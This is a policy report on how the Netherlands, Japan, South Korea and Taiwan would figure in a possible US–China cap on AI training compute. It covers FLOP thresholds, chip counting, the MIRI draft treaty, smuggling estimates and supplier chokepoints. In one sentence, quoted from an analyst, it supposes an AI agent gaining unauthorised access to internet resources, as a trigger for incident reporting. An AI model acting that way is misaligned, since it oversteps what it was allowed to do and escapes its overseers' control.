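# Chip-supplying states and the order of joining a US–China agreement to limit AI compute

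## Chips, compute limits and the US–China talks

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the processing power, or "compute", used for artificial intelligence. Compute comes from AI chips, which are specialised processors such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. The companies that train the most capable AI systems run tens of thousands of these chips in data centres. Most of those companies are American or Chinese, so proposals for an international limit tend to start with the United States and China.

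Neither the United States nor China makes the most advanced chips alone. Much of the machinery, materials, memory and factory work comes from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (the "supplier states", a label that implies no position on Taiwan's status). A bilateral US–China agreement would therefore depend on four governments that had not signed it. Those four might have to join at the start for the limit to hold, but they might instead be able to join later, or do better by forming their own group.

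### Why limits count computation

To train an AI model, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its output improves. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform. As a rule of thumb, that total for the usual kind of language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the correction takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens thus needs about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

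Regulators like this number because more training compute has generally produced more capable models, and because developers can estimate the total before a run begins, whereas they can test a model's capabilities only once it exists. Compute also has a physical footprint, unlike an algorithm, which anyone can copy in minutes. A hundred thousand chips fill a very large building and draw as much power as a small city. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 puts its main threshold at 10²⁶. Developers that exceed these thresholds take on extra duties, whereas a compute limit would prohibit anyone from exceeding it.

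The number of FLOP used in training is a rough proxy for a model's ability. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed ceiling would permit stronger systems every year unless the parties lowered it. A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, and that count does not include the extra computation.

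A cap on training FLOP bans training runs above a set size, but a country could still own any number of chips and use them for other work, such as serving customers or forecasting the weather. This cap is hard to check because a building full of chips looks much the same from the outside whatever the chips are computing. A cap on unmonitored chips limits how many chips a party may keep outside the places where inspectors can watch. It does not by itself restrict how a party uses its monitored chips, but it limits what anyone could do in secret. The two caps complement each other, and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, contains both.

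A limit on training compute can be converted into a number of chips, usually Nvidia H100s (analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents"). An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 7,900 H100s working for a year, or 95,000 working for a month. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 79 H100s working for a year. A stricter cap is harder to police because a smaller hidden stock of chips is enough to break it.

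### One chip, from design to data centre

The H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, took a fairly typical route from design to manufacture. Nvidia's engineers, many of them in California, designed it with software that comes mainly from American companies. The resulting files describe some 80 billion transistors. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sent the files to Taiwan, where TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes the chips.

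TSMC begins with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across, often from a Japanese supplier. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, another Japanese speciality, and prints the circuit pattern on it with light, a step called lithography. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. After each exposure, other machines, mostly from American and Japanese makers, etch the pattern into the surface, lay down new material and check for defects. TSMC repeats the cycle for dozens of layers, which takes months.

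A processor this fast would sit idle much of the time if it had to fetch data from ordinary memory, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor. SK hynix in South Korea was the first to supply HBM for the H100. Samsung, also South Korean, and the American firm Micron make HBM too.

The next step is packaging, back in Taiwan, where TSMC mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon whose wiring carries data between them. Shortages of packaging capacity have at times limited the output of AI chips as much as anything in fabrication.

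Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese firms with plants in several countries, build the packaged chips into servers, usually with eight H100s in each. The servers go to a data centre, which could be in Virginia or Malaysia. Its users may be in another country, since companies rent out computing time across borders. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted some of this renting by limiting who may use certain advanced chips remotely. China's foreign affairs and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the state-run newspaper Global Times.

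China also makes its own AI chips. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, a Shanghai company, fabricates them without EUV machines but still uses a good deal of imported equipment.

### When a cap binds

A US–China cap on AI compute binds only if neither party, nor any third country, can assemble enough untracked chips to exceed it. Untracked chips are AI chips that nobody has declared under the agreement. "Binds" here means that the cap limits compute in practice, so an informal understanding could bind and a legally binding treaty could fail to.

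Untracked chips could come from existing stock that a party leaves off its declaration, from a domestic factory whose output it under-reports, or from purchases abroad through middlemen. Supplier states are relevant to all three. Their companies' sales records would let inspectors check a declaration without trusting the party that made it, and their chipmaking machines affect how fast China can add factories.

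The third-country part of the definition matters because another government could undermine the agreement even if the United States and China both complied fully. If that government bought 100,000 chips and trained a model past the agreed limit, no one would have broken the agreement. But the two parties would have lost much of what they signed it for, and each would have a reason to withdraw before the other did. They could not prevent this by declaring their own chips honestly, so someone has to control what the factories sell to everyone else.

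A US–China agreement may not need all four supplier states to sign. US export rules already shape much of what their companies sell, and the United States has begun to gather partners in a supply-chain initiative called Pax Silica. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists Japan and South Korea as having joined the initiative's declaration of 15 November 2026. If US pressure on suppliers is enough, only the United States and China might need to sign. If it is not, or if China will not accept a cap whose supply side the United States alone controls, the order in which the supplier states join would matter a great deal.

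### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

As of late November 2026, there is no public sign that the United States and China are negotiating a compute limit. Their AI talks concern accidents, model testing and human control. Both governments have resisted calls to slow development.

The United States and China have talked about AI before, without much result. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping announced in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI risks, and officials met in Geneva about six months later. According to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026), the Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese concentrated on US export controls, which they thought Washington had designed to hamper them. Officials had described the meeting as the first of several, but there was no second, although Biden and Xi agreed in late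 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The failure in Geneva matters for any compute limit because access to chips would be central to the negotiation.

In May 2026 Donald Trump went to Beijing, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the trip announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and a return visit by Xi in the autumn. Chips were goods to trade in this phase of the relationship. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the summit, a collection of expert comment from Stanford, noted that Washington had eased controls on some AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, while keeping tight controls on high-end chips and advanced lithography equipment. Beijing had suspended export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November.

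AI moved up the agenda over the summer. Asia Times (2026) expected the September summit in Washington to focus on the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property. Shortly before the summit, Chinese and US teams held talks on AI during trade consultations, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

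Two days later the governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, along with faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, to meet by November.

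The channel is modest, but setting it up would still take a fair amount of work. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would first need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Unlike the channel, a compute limit would require both governments to count chips and state how large training runs are, with much more intrusive checks.

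US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Of the items he listed, the exchange of testing methods comes closest to arms control, but it would leave each side free to train whatever models it wanted.

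Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The primary account is Chinese, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention compute. A day after the meeting, the US government had not published its own account, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

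On 20 November, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI system should launch a major military operation on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of his claim. The claim calls for some caution because Xinhua's account contains only the general line about human control, with no military pledge. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

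Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reported that Trump told APEC leaders the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, though he also said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Xi's tone is softer. His requests for coordination, safeguards and human control could be read as an opening, but they fall far short of an offer to cap training runs. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported in September that both men had rebuffed calls from inside the US technology industry to slow the pace of development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited September results may be close to the most that the relationship can bear, VOA reported. He points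 out that the United States is ahead in AI, while China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. On that view, each side would expect to lose something under a cap.

The United States still controls chip sales to China unilaterally. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that China had placed few orders for it as it tried to build its own chips. Such a rule restricts China but leaves the United States free to build as much compute as it likes, so Beijing has little reason to see it as a step towards a mutual cap.

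A fourth meeting should follow at the G20 summit near Miami. TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026), a Slovak agency report from 27 November, gives the summit's dates as 14–15 December. Reporters expect the meeting to deal mostly with trade, specifically final tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports in each direction and the future of the trade truce. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

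## Counting chips: what a compute limit needs from the countries that make them

Nobody can count hidden chips directly. Inspectors have to begin with all the chips that ought to exist and subtract the ones they can account for:

untracked chips = existing stock + new production − retired chips − declared chips

The existing stock is every AI chip in the world on the day the agreement takes effect, and new production is every AI chip that factories have finished since then. Retired chips have failed or been scrapped. Declared chips are on the lists that the parties give to inspectors. An inspector running the sum for one country would add imports to new production and subtract exports.

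Suppose 20 million chips existed at the start, factories made another 10 million, owners scrapped 1 million and the parties declared 28.9 million. That leaves 100,000 untracked chips. This is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors in those numbers can change it a lot. If the estimate of the starting stock were off by 1%, the error would be 200,000 chips, twice the number of untracked chips.

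The terms need to be in H100-equivalents because a count of physical chips can mislead. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia sold nearly a million H20s in 2024, but that these slowed-down chips, made for the Chinese market, came to only about 144,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts between chips by comparing their rated peak speeds, which can differ from speeds in use.

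### Evidence for each term

| Evidence | Term it helps to fill | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory output | New production | TSMC; Chinese factories for chips made in China | Scrap can hide working chips |
| Memory shipments | New production, as a cross-check | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory per chip varies |
| Sales records | Existing stock, new production | Chip designers, server makers, distributors | They show the buyer, not the present holder |
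| Inspections | Declared chips, retired chips | Governments that admit inspectors | Inspectors must know where to go |
| Power use | Untracked chips, directly | Utilities, satellite operators | Small sites do not stand out |

Factory records alone would probably not reveal a small leak of processors, even though TSMC knows how many wafers it has processed and how many finished processors it has packaged. The two counts never match exactly, because some processors fail their tests. If a factory scraps one processor in ten, a leak of one in a thousand is only 1% of the scrap, so inspectors would have to watch the factory destroy its rejects.

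Memory shipments offer a second way to estimate how many processors were made. Epoch AI estimates how much memory bandwidth has shipped by multiplying each chip's bandwidth by the number of chips sold, and an inspector could work in the other direction, from memory to processors. If memory makers shipped 6 million stacks for a processor that uses six, chipmakers can have finished at most 1 million of those processors. The method is less reliable when products overlap. Nvidia reports its sales of the H100 and the H200 together although the two carry different memory, so Epoch has to model when buyers switched.

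Power use is the only evidence in the table that can directly point to an undeclared site. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and Epoch estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would therefore need about 14 megawatts. It would require a substation and give off a lot of heat. A cluster of 100 would need 140 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary industrial building.

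### The MIRI draft as a worked case

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MIRI draft treaty, which is meant to specify every term. Its limits are strict because its purpose is to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human ability at all mental tasks. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of models that predate the agreement would face a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, because many of those models are already public and nobody can recall them.

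Developers had already exceeded the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling when the draft appeared. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. They consider training compute a second-best measure, as do Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart in an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Ideally, an international body would approve each system based on a safety case (a structured argument that it is safe), but Scher and Thiergart think the science is too immature for that.

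To make the FLOP limits enforceable, the draft also restricts hardware. Any group of connected or co-located chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would exceed this limit. At the assumed speed, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner who stays under the hardware limit could therefore do some medium-sized training in secret, but a prohibited run would be very slow.

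Article V, on chip consolidation, gives governments 120 days to find every covered cluster on their territory and either move it into a declared facility or declare the facility where it stands. They must submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so a party cannot shrink its declaration by claiming that chips have failed.

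Article VI covers new production. Monitoring begins with the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory and continues through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips reach a declared facility. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of an executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. The rule for equipment is stricter because a chip loses its value within a few years, while a country could use equipment to build up a chip industry inside the agreement and then leave. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or equipment to non-members.

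Article VI would do little if only the United States and China signed. It would bind factories in those two countries, but most of the world's AI processors are made in Taiwan. ASML could also still sell chipmaking machines to a third country without asking the council. The production half of the draft therefore can't work as written without some commitment from the supplier states, or at least from their companies.

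Other verification proposals focus more on the data centre. Mauricio Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups its methods into six layers, some built into chips, some attached around them and some relying on people. The methods include taps on network cables, sensors that measure computation from outside the chip and partial re-runs of declared work to check that the results match. Article VII of the MIRI draft, on chip use, also relies on inspectors, power readings and re-runs. Scher and colleagues also cite *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School, as a source for their monitoring scheme.

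Taps, sensors and re-runs can show what a known chip is computing, but they cannot find a chip in a warehouse that no inspector has visited. Whistleblower programmes, which Baker and colleagues also include, can sometimes reveal such chips. The MIRI draft relies on supply records to find unknown chips, so it depends more on the supplier states than a scheme that begins at the data centre. The draft's timetable is also too short for this search. Article V gives governments 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, but an appendix puts the expected search time for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips at two years.

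### How large a leak matters

Suppose factories leave 0.1% of a year's production off the register. Converting that share into a number of chips requires a rough annual total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales above 15 million H100-equivalents, in data published on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch's quarterly estimates put sales up to the end of 2024 at between 6 and 7 million, so at least 8 million seem to have been sold in 2025. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, production in 2026 would be around 20 million H100-equivalents.

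The true figure for 2026 could well be higher, since Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter alone. But 20 million is good enough for the example, and 0.1% of it is 20,000.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days. The table below applies the same rate to other caps and numbers of chips.

| Cap on training | 100 untracked chips | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
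|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 117 days | 1.2 days | 14 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2 years | 12 days | 6 days | 1.2 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32 years | 117 days | 58 days | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320 years | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 117 days |

These times assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that reach half their peak speed, which the paper calls optimistic. At the previous section's slower rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, every time in the table would be about two and a half times as long. Ten thousand chips would take about three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about eight years to reach 10²⁷.

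Under either assumption, a leak of 0.1% would be enough to break a 10²⁴ FLOP cap within days, while breaking a 10²⁷ cap would take a year or more. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 10²⁷ cap would be about twice that, and the two governments might find it much easier to accept than MIRI's.

Someone who wants to finish a forbidden run in about four months needs 100 chips under a 10²⁴ cap, or 0.0005% of 20 million chips. That is about a dozen servers, which would fit in a lorry. Under a 10²⁷ cap, they need 100,000 chips, or 0.5% of the 20 million, and a building that draws roughly 140 megawatts.

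The height of the cap therefore determines how early the supplier states are needed. Satellites and electricity data would have a good chance of revealing the 140-megawatt building, and the United States and China could collect both without any other country's agreement, but satellites will not find a dozen servers. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful to foreign inspectors for every cluster size from 100,000 chips down to 16, while they give satellite and power monitoring no value at 100 chips or fewer. These ratings are untested judgements, but the difference in scale makes them plausible. A cap near 10²⁴ FLOP would need factory-level tracking from the first day.

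A high cap gives the parties more time to bring in the suppliers, but that time is limited. If production kept growing 2.5-fold a year and 0.1% of it still escaped, another 50,000 chips would escape in 2027. Together with the 20,000 from 2026, they could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than six months. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so after three years a run of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP might match what had once taken 10²⁷.

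Growth in production also makes delay more damaging. If output keeps rising 2.5-fold a year, each year's chips make up about 60% of all the computing capacity ever shipped. If the supplier states joined a year late, the chips providing most of that capacity would have left the factory without inspection. The suppliers could hand over their old records, which would fill in some of the missing information, but inspectors could not go back and observe where the chips went.

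The growth rate may not hold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Slower growth would make a late start less damaging, but it would not make a 10²⁴ cap easier to enforce, because one diverted lorry-load of chips is enough to breach it.

### Chips already in the world

Supplier records are much less help with the existing stock of chips. They can show that a server maker in Taiwan received 8,000 processors in 2023 and that a distributor in Singapore bought the finished machines. But the machines may have changed hands several times since then, and a buyer who meant to hide them would have avoided leaving a record.

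Little is known about how many chips have been smuggled into China. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. Trade statistics give a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 H100s, or somewhat fewer if the sum covers whole servers. This one route could therefore account for about the low end of MIRI's estimate.

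If one organisation gathered 100,000 of these smuggled chips in one place, it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. The chips are probably spread among many companies that bought them for ordinary commercial work, and nobody has shown that the Chinese state holds a hidden reserve. But an American negotiator could not rule one out from the records of TSMC or Nvidia, because the smuggled chips are recorded there as sales to other buyers.

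Beijing has a similar doubt about the American stock. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject a scheme of voluntary declarations. They also reject waiting for new production to far outnumber the old stock, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whether those chips are 10% of the world's total or 1%.

Public estimates cannot close the gap either. Epoch AI mostly infers chip numbers from company revenue and typical prices, and the high end of its range for a single product is usually about twice the low end. It covers only the five largest designers. It also estimates Chinese holdings of Nvidia chips from reported revenue, which would miss chips that reached China through a Malaysian front company. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years, but its sales totals still include chips that have gone out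 of service.

Chips that reported their own location would make the stock far easier to count. Current chips lack the firmware to do this, and an owner who wanted to hide chips could refuse to install it. Scher and colleagues think that chip security strong enough to withstand a capable state is probably two to five years away. Until then, people have to check sites in person. Their plan starts with the largest data centres, uses sales records, interviews and power data to find the others, and sends inspectors to suspicious sites, including aluminium smelters that may have been converted into data centres. Supplier records would give inspectors useful leads, but the governments that control the sites would still have to let them in.

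### Supplier records cover American chips better than Chinese ones

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself. The United States therefore has about seven-eighths of the two countries' combined compute. Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

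Most of the processors in those companies' data centres came from Taiwanese factories, and much of the memory from South Korea. If TSMC, SK hynix and Samsung opened their sales records to both parties, Chinese inspectors could add up the chips American firms had received and compare the total with what the US government had declared. Scher and colleagues think even a classified American project would probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, so it would also show up in the records to some extent.

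American inspectors would learn much less from the same records. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to New York Times figures that the newsletter Chip Briefing cites in *Weekly*. Supplier records cover the chips in that total that foreign companies sold openly, such as H20s, but not the Ascend chips that SMIC makes for Huawei. Outsiders can count the Ascend chips only with access to Chinese factories, and these chips' share of the total will grow as China replaces imports.

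A purely bilateral agreement would reverse the imbalance. American inspectors could visit SMIC's factories. Chinese inspectors could visit data centres in Virginia, but the factories that made the chips in them would mostly be in Taiwan, outside the treaty. Beijing would have to take Washington's word for how many chips had arrived. Under a mutual cap, China may have a stronger interest than the United States in the supplier states' records, although Americans usually argue for involving those states because they help to keep chips away from China.

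China has reason to want the suppliers' records, though it arguably needs them less because American companies disclose far more than Huawei does. Epoch can estimate the American stock only because those companies publish accounts and talk to investors about their sales. But that estimate could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips, which would do little to reassure a government worried about a secret project. The United States also already influences what the suppliers sell and to whom, so records that reached Beijing through Washington would be less useful to a Chinese negotiator than records that came straight from the factories.

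The United States and China could trade the two kinds of access, with China receiving supplier records and the United States gaining entry to Chinese chip factories. That entry would be hard to arrange. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors stand at the gates of each other's former missile plants for thirteen years and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, the vehicles that came out. Missiles are easy to recognize, but a crate of AI processors looks much like a crate of phone chips, so inspectors would probably need to go inside the factories. The draft leaves the exact methods to an unwritten annex.

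Foreign suppliers can still help a little in counting chips made in China. SMIC uses imported machines, and their makers know roughly how many wafers each machine can process. Korean memory firms know how many stacks they have sold to Chinese buyers. As long as Chinese factories need these imports, the two figures together can put an upper limit on how many Ascend chips China has made, though neither gives the actual number.

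## What the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each control

A supplier state can support a compute limit by refusing to sell a product or by reporting its sales. How quickly a refusal takes effect depends mostly on how close the product is to a finished chip. If Taiwan withheld packaged AI processors, data centres would receive fewer of them within days. But if the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, factories that already own them would keep printing chips for years.

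Epoch AI estimates that a processor and its memory enter advanced packaging about eight weeks before the finished chip is sold. If packaging plants refused new work but finished what they had already started, about eight weeks of output would still reach buyers. At the rough 2026 rate of 20 million H100-equivalents a year, that is about 3 million, more than twice what all Chinese companies held at the end of 2025.

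### The Netherlands: lithography machines and their upkeep

ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, sold 113 new lithography systems of all types in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

There is no near substitute for EUV. UBS analysts compared Chinese patents on light sources and lasers with ASML's and concluded that China's programme is roughly where ASML was in 2004. They expect no viable Chinese alternative within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Patents are indirect evidence, and a secret state programme might not file them. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also called the likelihood of major Chinese competition "pretty low" in Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026).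 He has an interest in reassuring shareholders, but he conceded that losing access to ASML's tools would give China much more motivation to build its own.

A refusal to sell new EUV machines would take years to reduce the supply of AI chips, because it would mostly limit the capacity of factories that have not been built yet. Each machine needs months of installation and tuning before it produces much, and some customers are already asking about deliveries in 2029 and 2030.

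China has no EUV machines, so its chipmakers depend on ASML's older immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. Chinese factories use them to make Huawei's Ascend chips, as the Dutch technology site IO+ notes in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has most of this market too, but Japan's Nikon also makes immersion machines, so a Dutch refusal would work much better if Japan matched it. UBS expects Chinese firms to make immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, so this pressure may not work for long.

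Stopping maintenance would work faster than stopping sales because lithography machines regularly need spare parts, software and visits from engineers. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that China has more than 300 ASML machines and that yields, the share of usable chips, degrade 12 to 18 months after servicing stops. It also reports Chinese stockpiling, which could lengthen the delay. A maintenance cutoff would therefore be too slow to interrupt a forbidden training run, which might last only a few months. The threat of losing ASML's engineers might still deter a government that cares how its chip industry does over several years.

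The Netherlands can count the machines that ASML has installed, but not AI chips. Even a count of machines can lead to disputes. In June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that Washington feared one of the company's top machines had ended up in China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there.

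### Japan: materials and the machines around lithography

Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and some critical machinery, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. No single Japanese company has a position like ASML's. Tokyo Electron probably has the strongest, with about 90% of the market for coater-developers by most industry estimates. These machines spread photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, on a wafer and develop it after exposure. Tokyo Electron and Screen Holdings are also leading makers of cleaning machines. In etching, Tokyo Electron competes with the larger American firm Lam Research, so a Japanese refusal would matter less there.

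In materials, four Japanese firms (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm) supply perhaps nine-tenths of the most advanced photoresist. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, also Japanese, make about half of the world's silicon wafers. These shares are rough because market researchers define each product differently. The nearest alternative suppliers of photoresist are DuPont of the United States and Dongjin Semichem of South Korea, and those of wafers are GlobalWafers of Taiwan and Siltronic of Germany. A chipmaker that changes its photoresist has to retune its process, which can take many months.

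Withholding machines would have the same slow effect as withholding ASML's, but withholding photoresist could work within months. Photoresist spoils in storage, usually in less than a year, so factories cannot stockpile much of it. If a factory has three months' supply when deliveries stop, it will complete its last wafers three months later. Epoch AI estimates that about ten weeks pass between the completion of a wafer and the sale of the finished AI chip, so AI chip output would fall after a little over five months.

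If Japan refused to supply photoresist, it would disrupt far more than AI chips. The factories that make AI chips also use photoresist to make phone and computer processors, and AI chips accounted for only a small share of their most advanced wafers in 2025. Japan would have to stop a lot of other chip production to reduce the supply of AI chips, so the threat is hard to believe except in a crisis.

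Japan has tried to use its chemical exports as leverage before, but companies avoided the restrictions. In July 2019 it began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and photoresist to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by moving production of these chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis cited in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A chemical plant is much easier to move than a supply chain for EUV machines, so a Japanese control would need to cover overseas subsidiaries to remain effective.

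Japan's wafer sales records would be of limited use to inspectors, because they show how many blank wafers a factory buys but not whether it turns them into phone chips or AI chips.

### South Korea: high-bandwidth memory

SK hynix had 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 33% and Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026; figures are rounded). South Korea's combined share has barely changed in a year, even though Samsung has been catching up with SK hynix fast. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, according to Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). Which company sells more hardly matters for a compute limit, because the South Korean government controls exports from both.

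Micron is the nearest substitute, but it could not replace four-fifths of the world's supply at short notice. It also makes most of its advanced memory in Japan and Taiwan, so the supplier states together host nearly all HBM production. The main Chinese candidate is CXMT. In the third quarter, it had 9% of the wider market for DRAM, the memory used to build HBM, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Counterpoint's HBM table does not list CXMT.

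A Korean refusal to supply memory would reduce AI chip output within two to four months, because memory enters the package 8 to 16 weeks before the finished chip is sold. Existing stocks would delay the drop slightly. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that the part meant for AI chips, about three-quarters, was mostly HBM. That HBM would equal about three weeks of world supply at the late-2025 rate.

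Little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could be diverted from other buyers, because the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025. Memory made up 63% of those designers' component spending by the end of that year, up from 52% in early 2024, so South Korea now supplies the components that account for the largest share of an AI chip's component cost.

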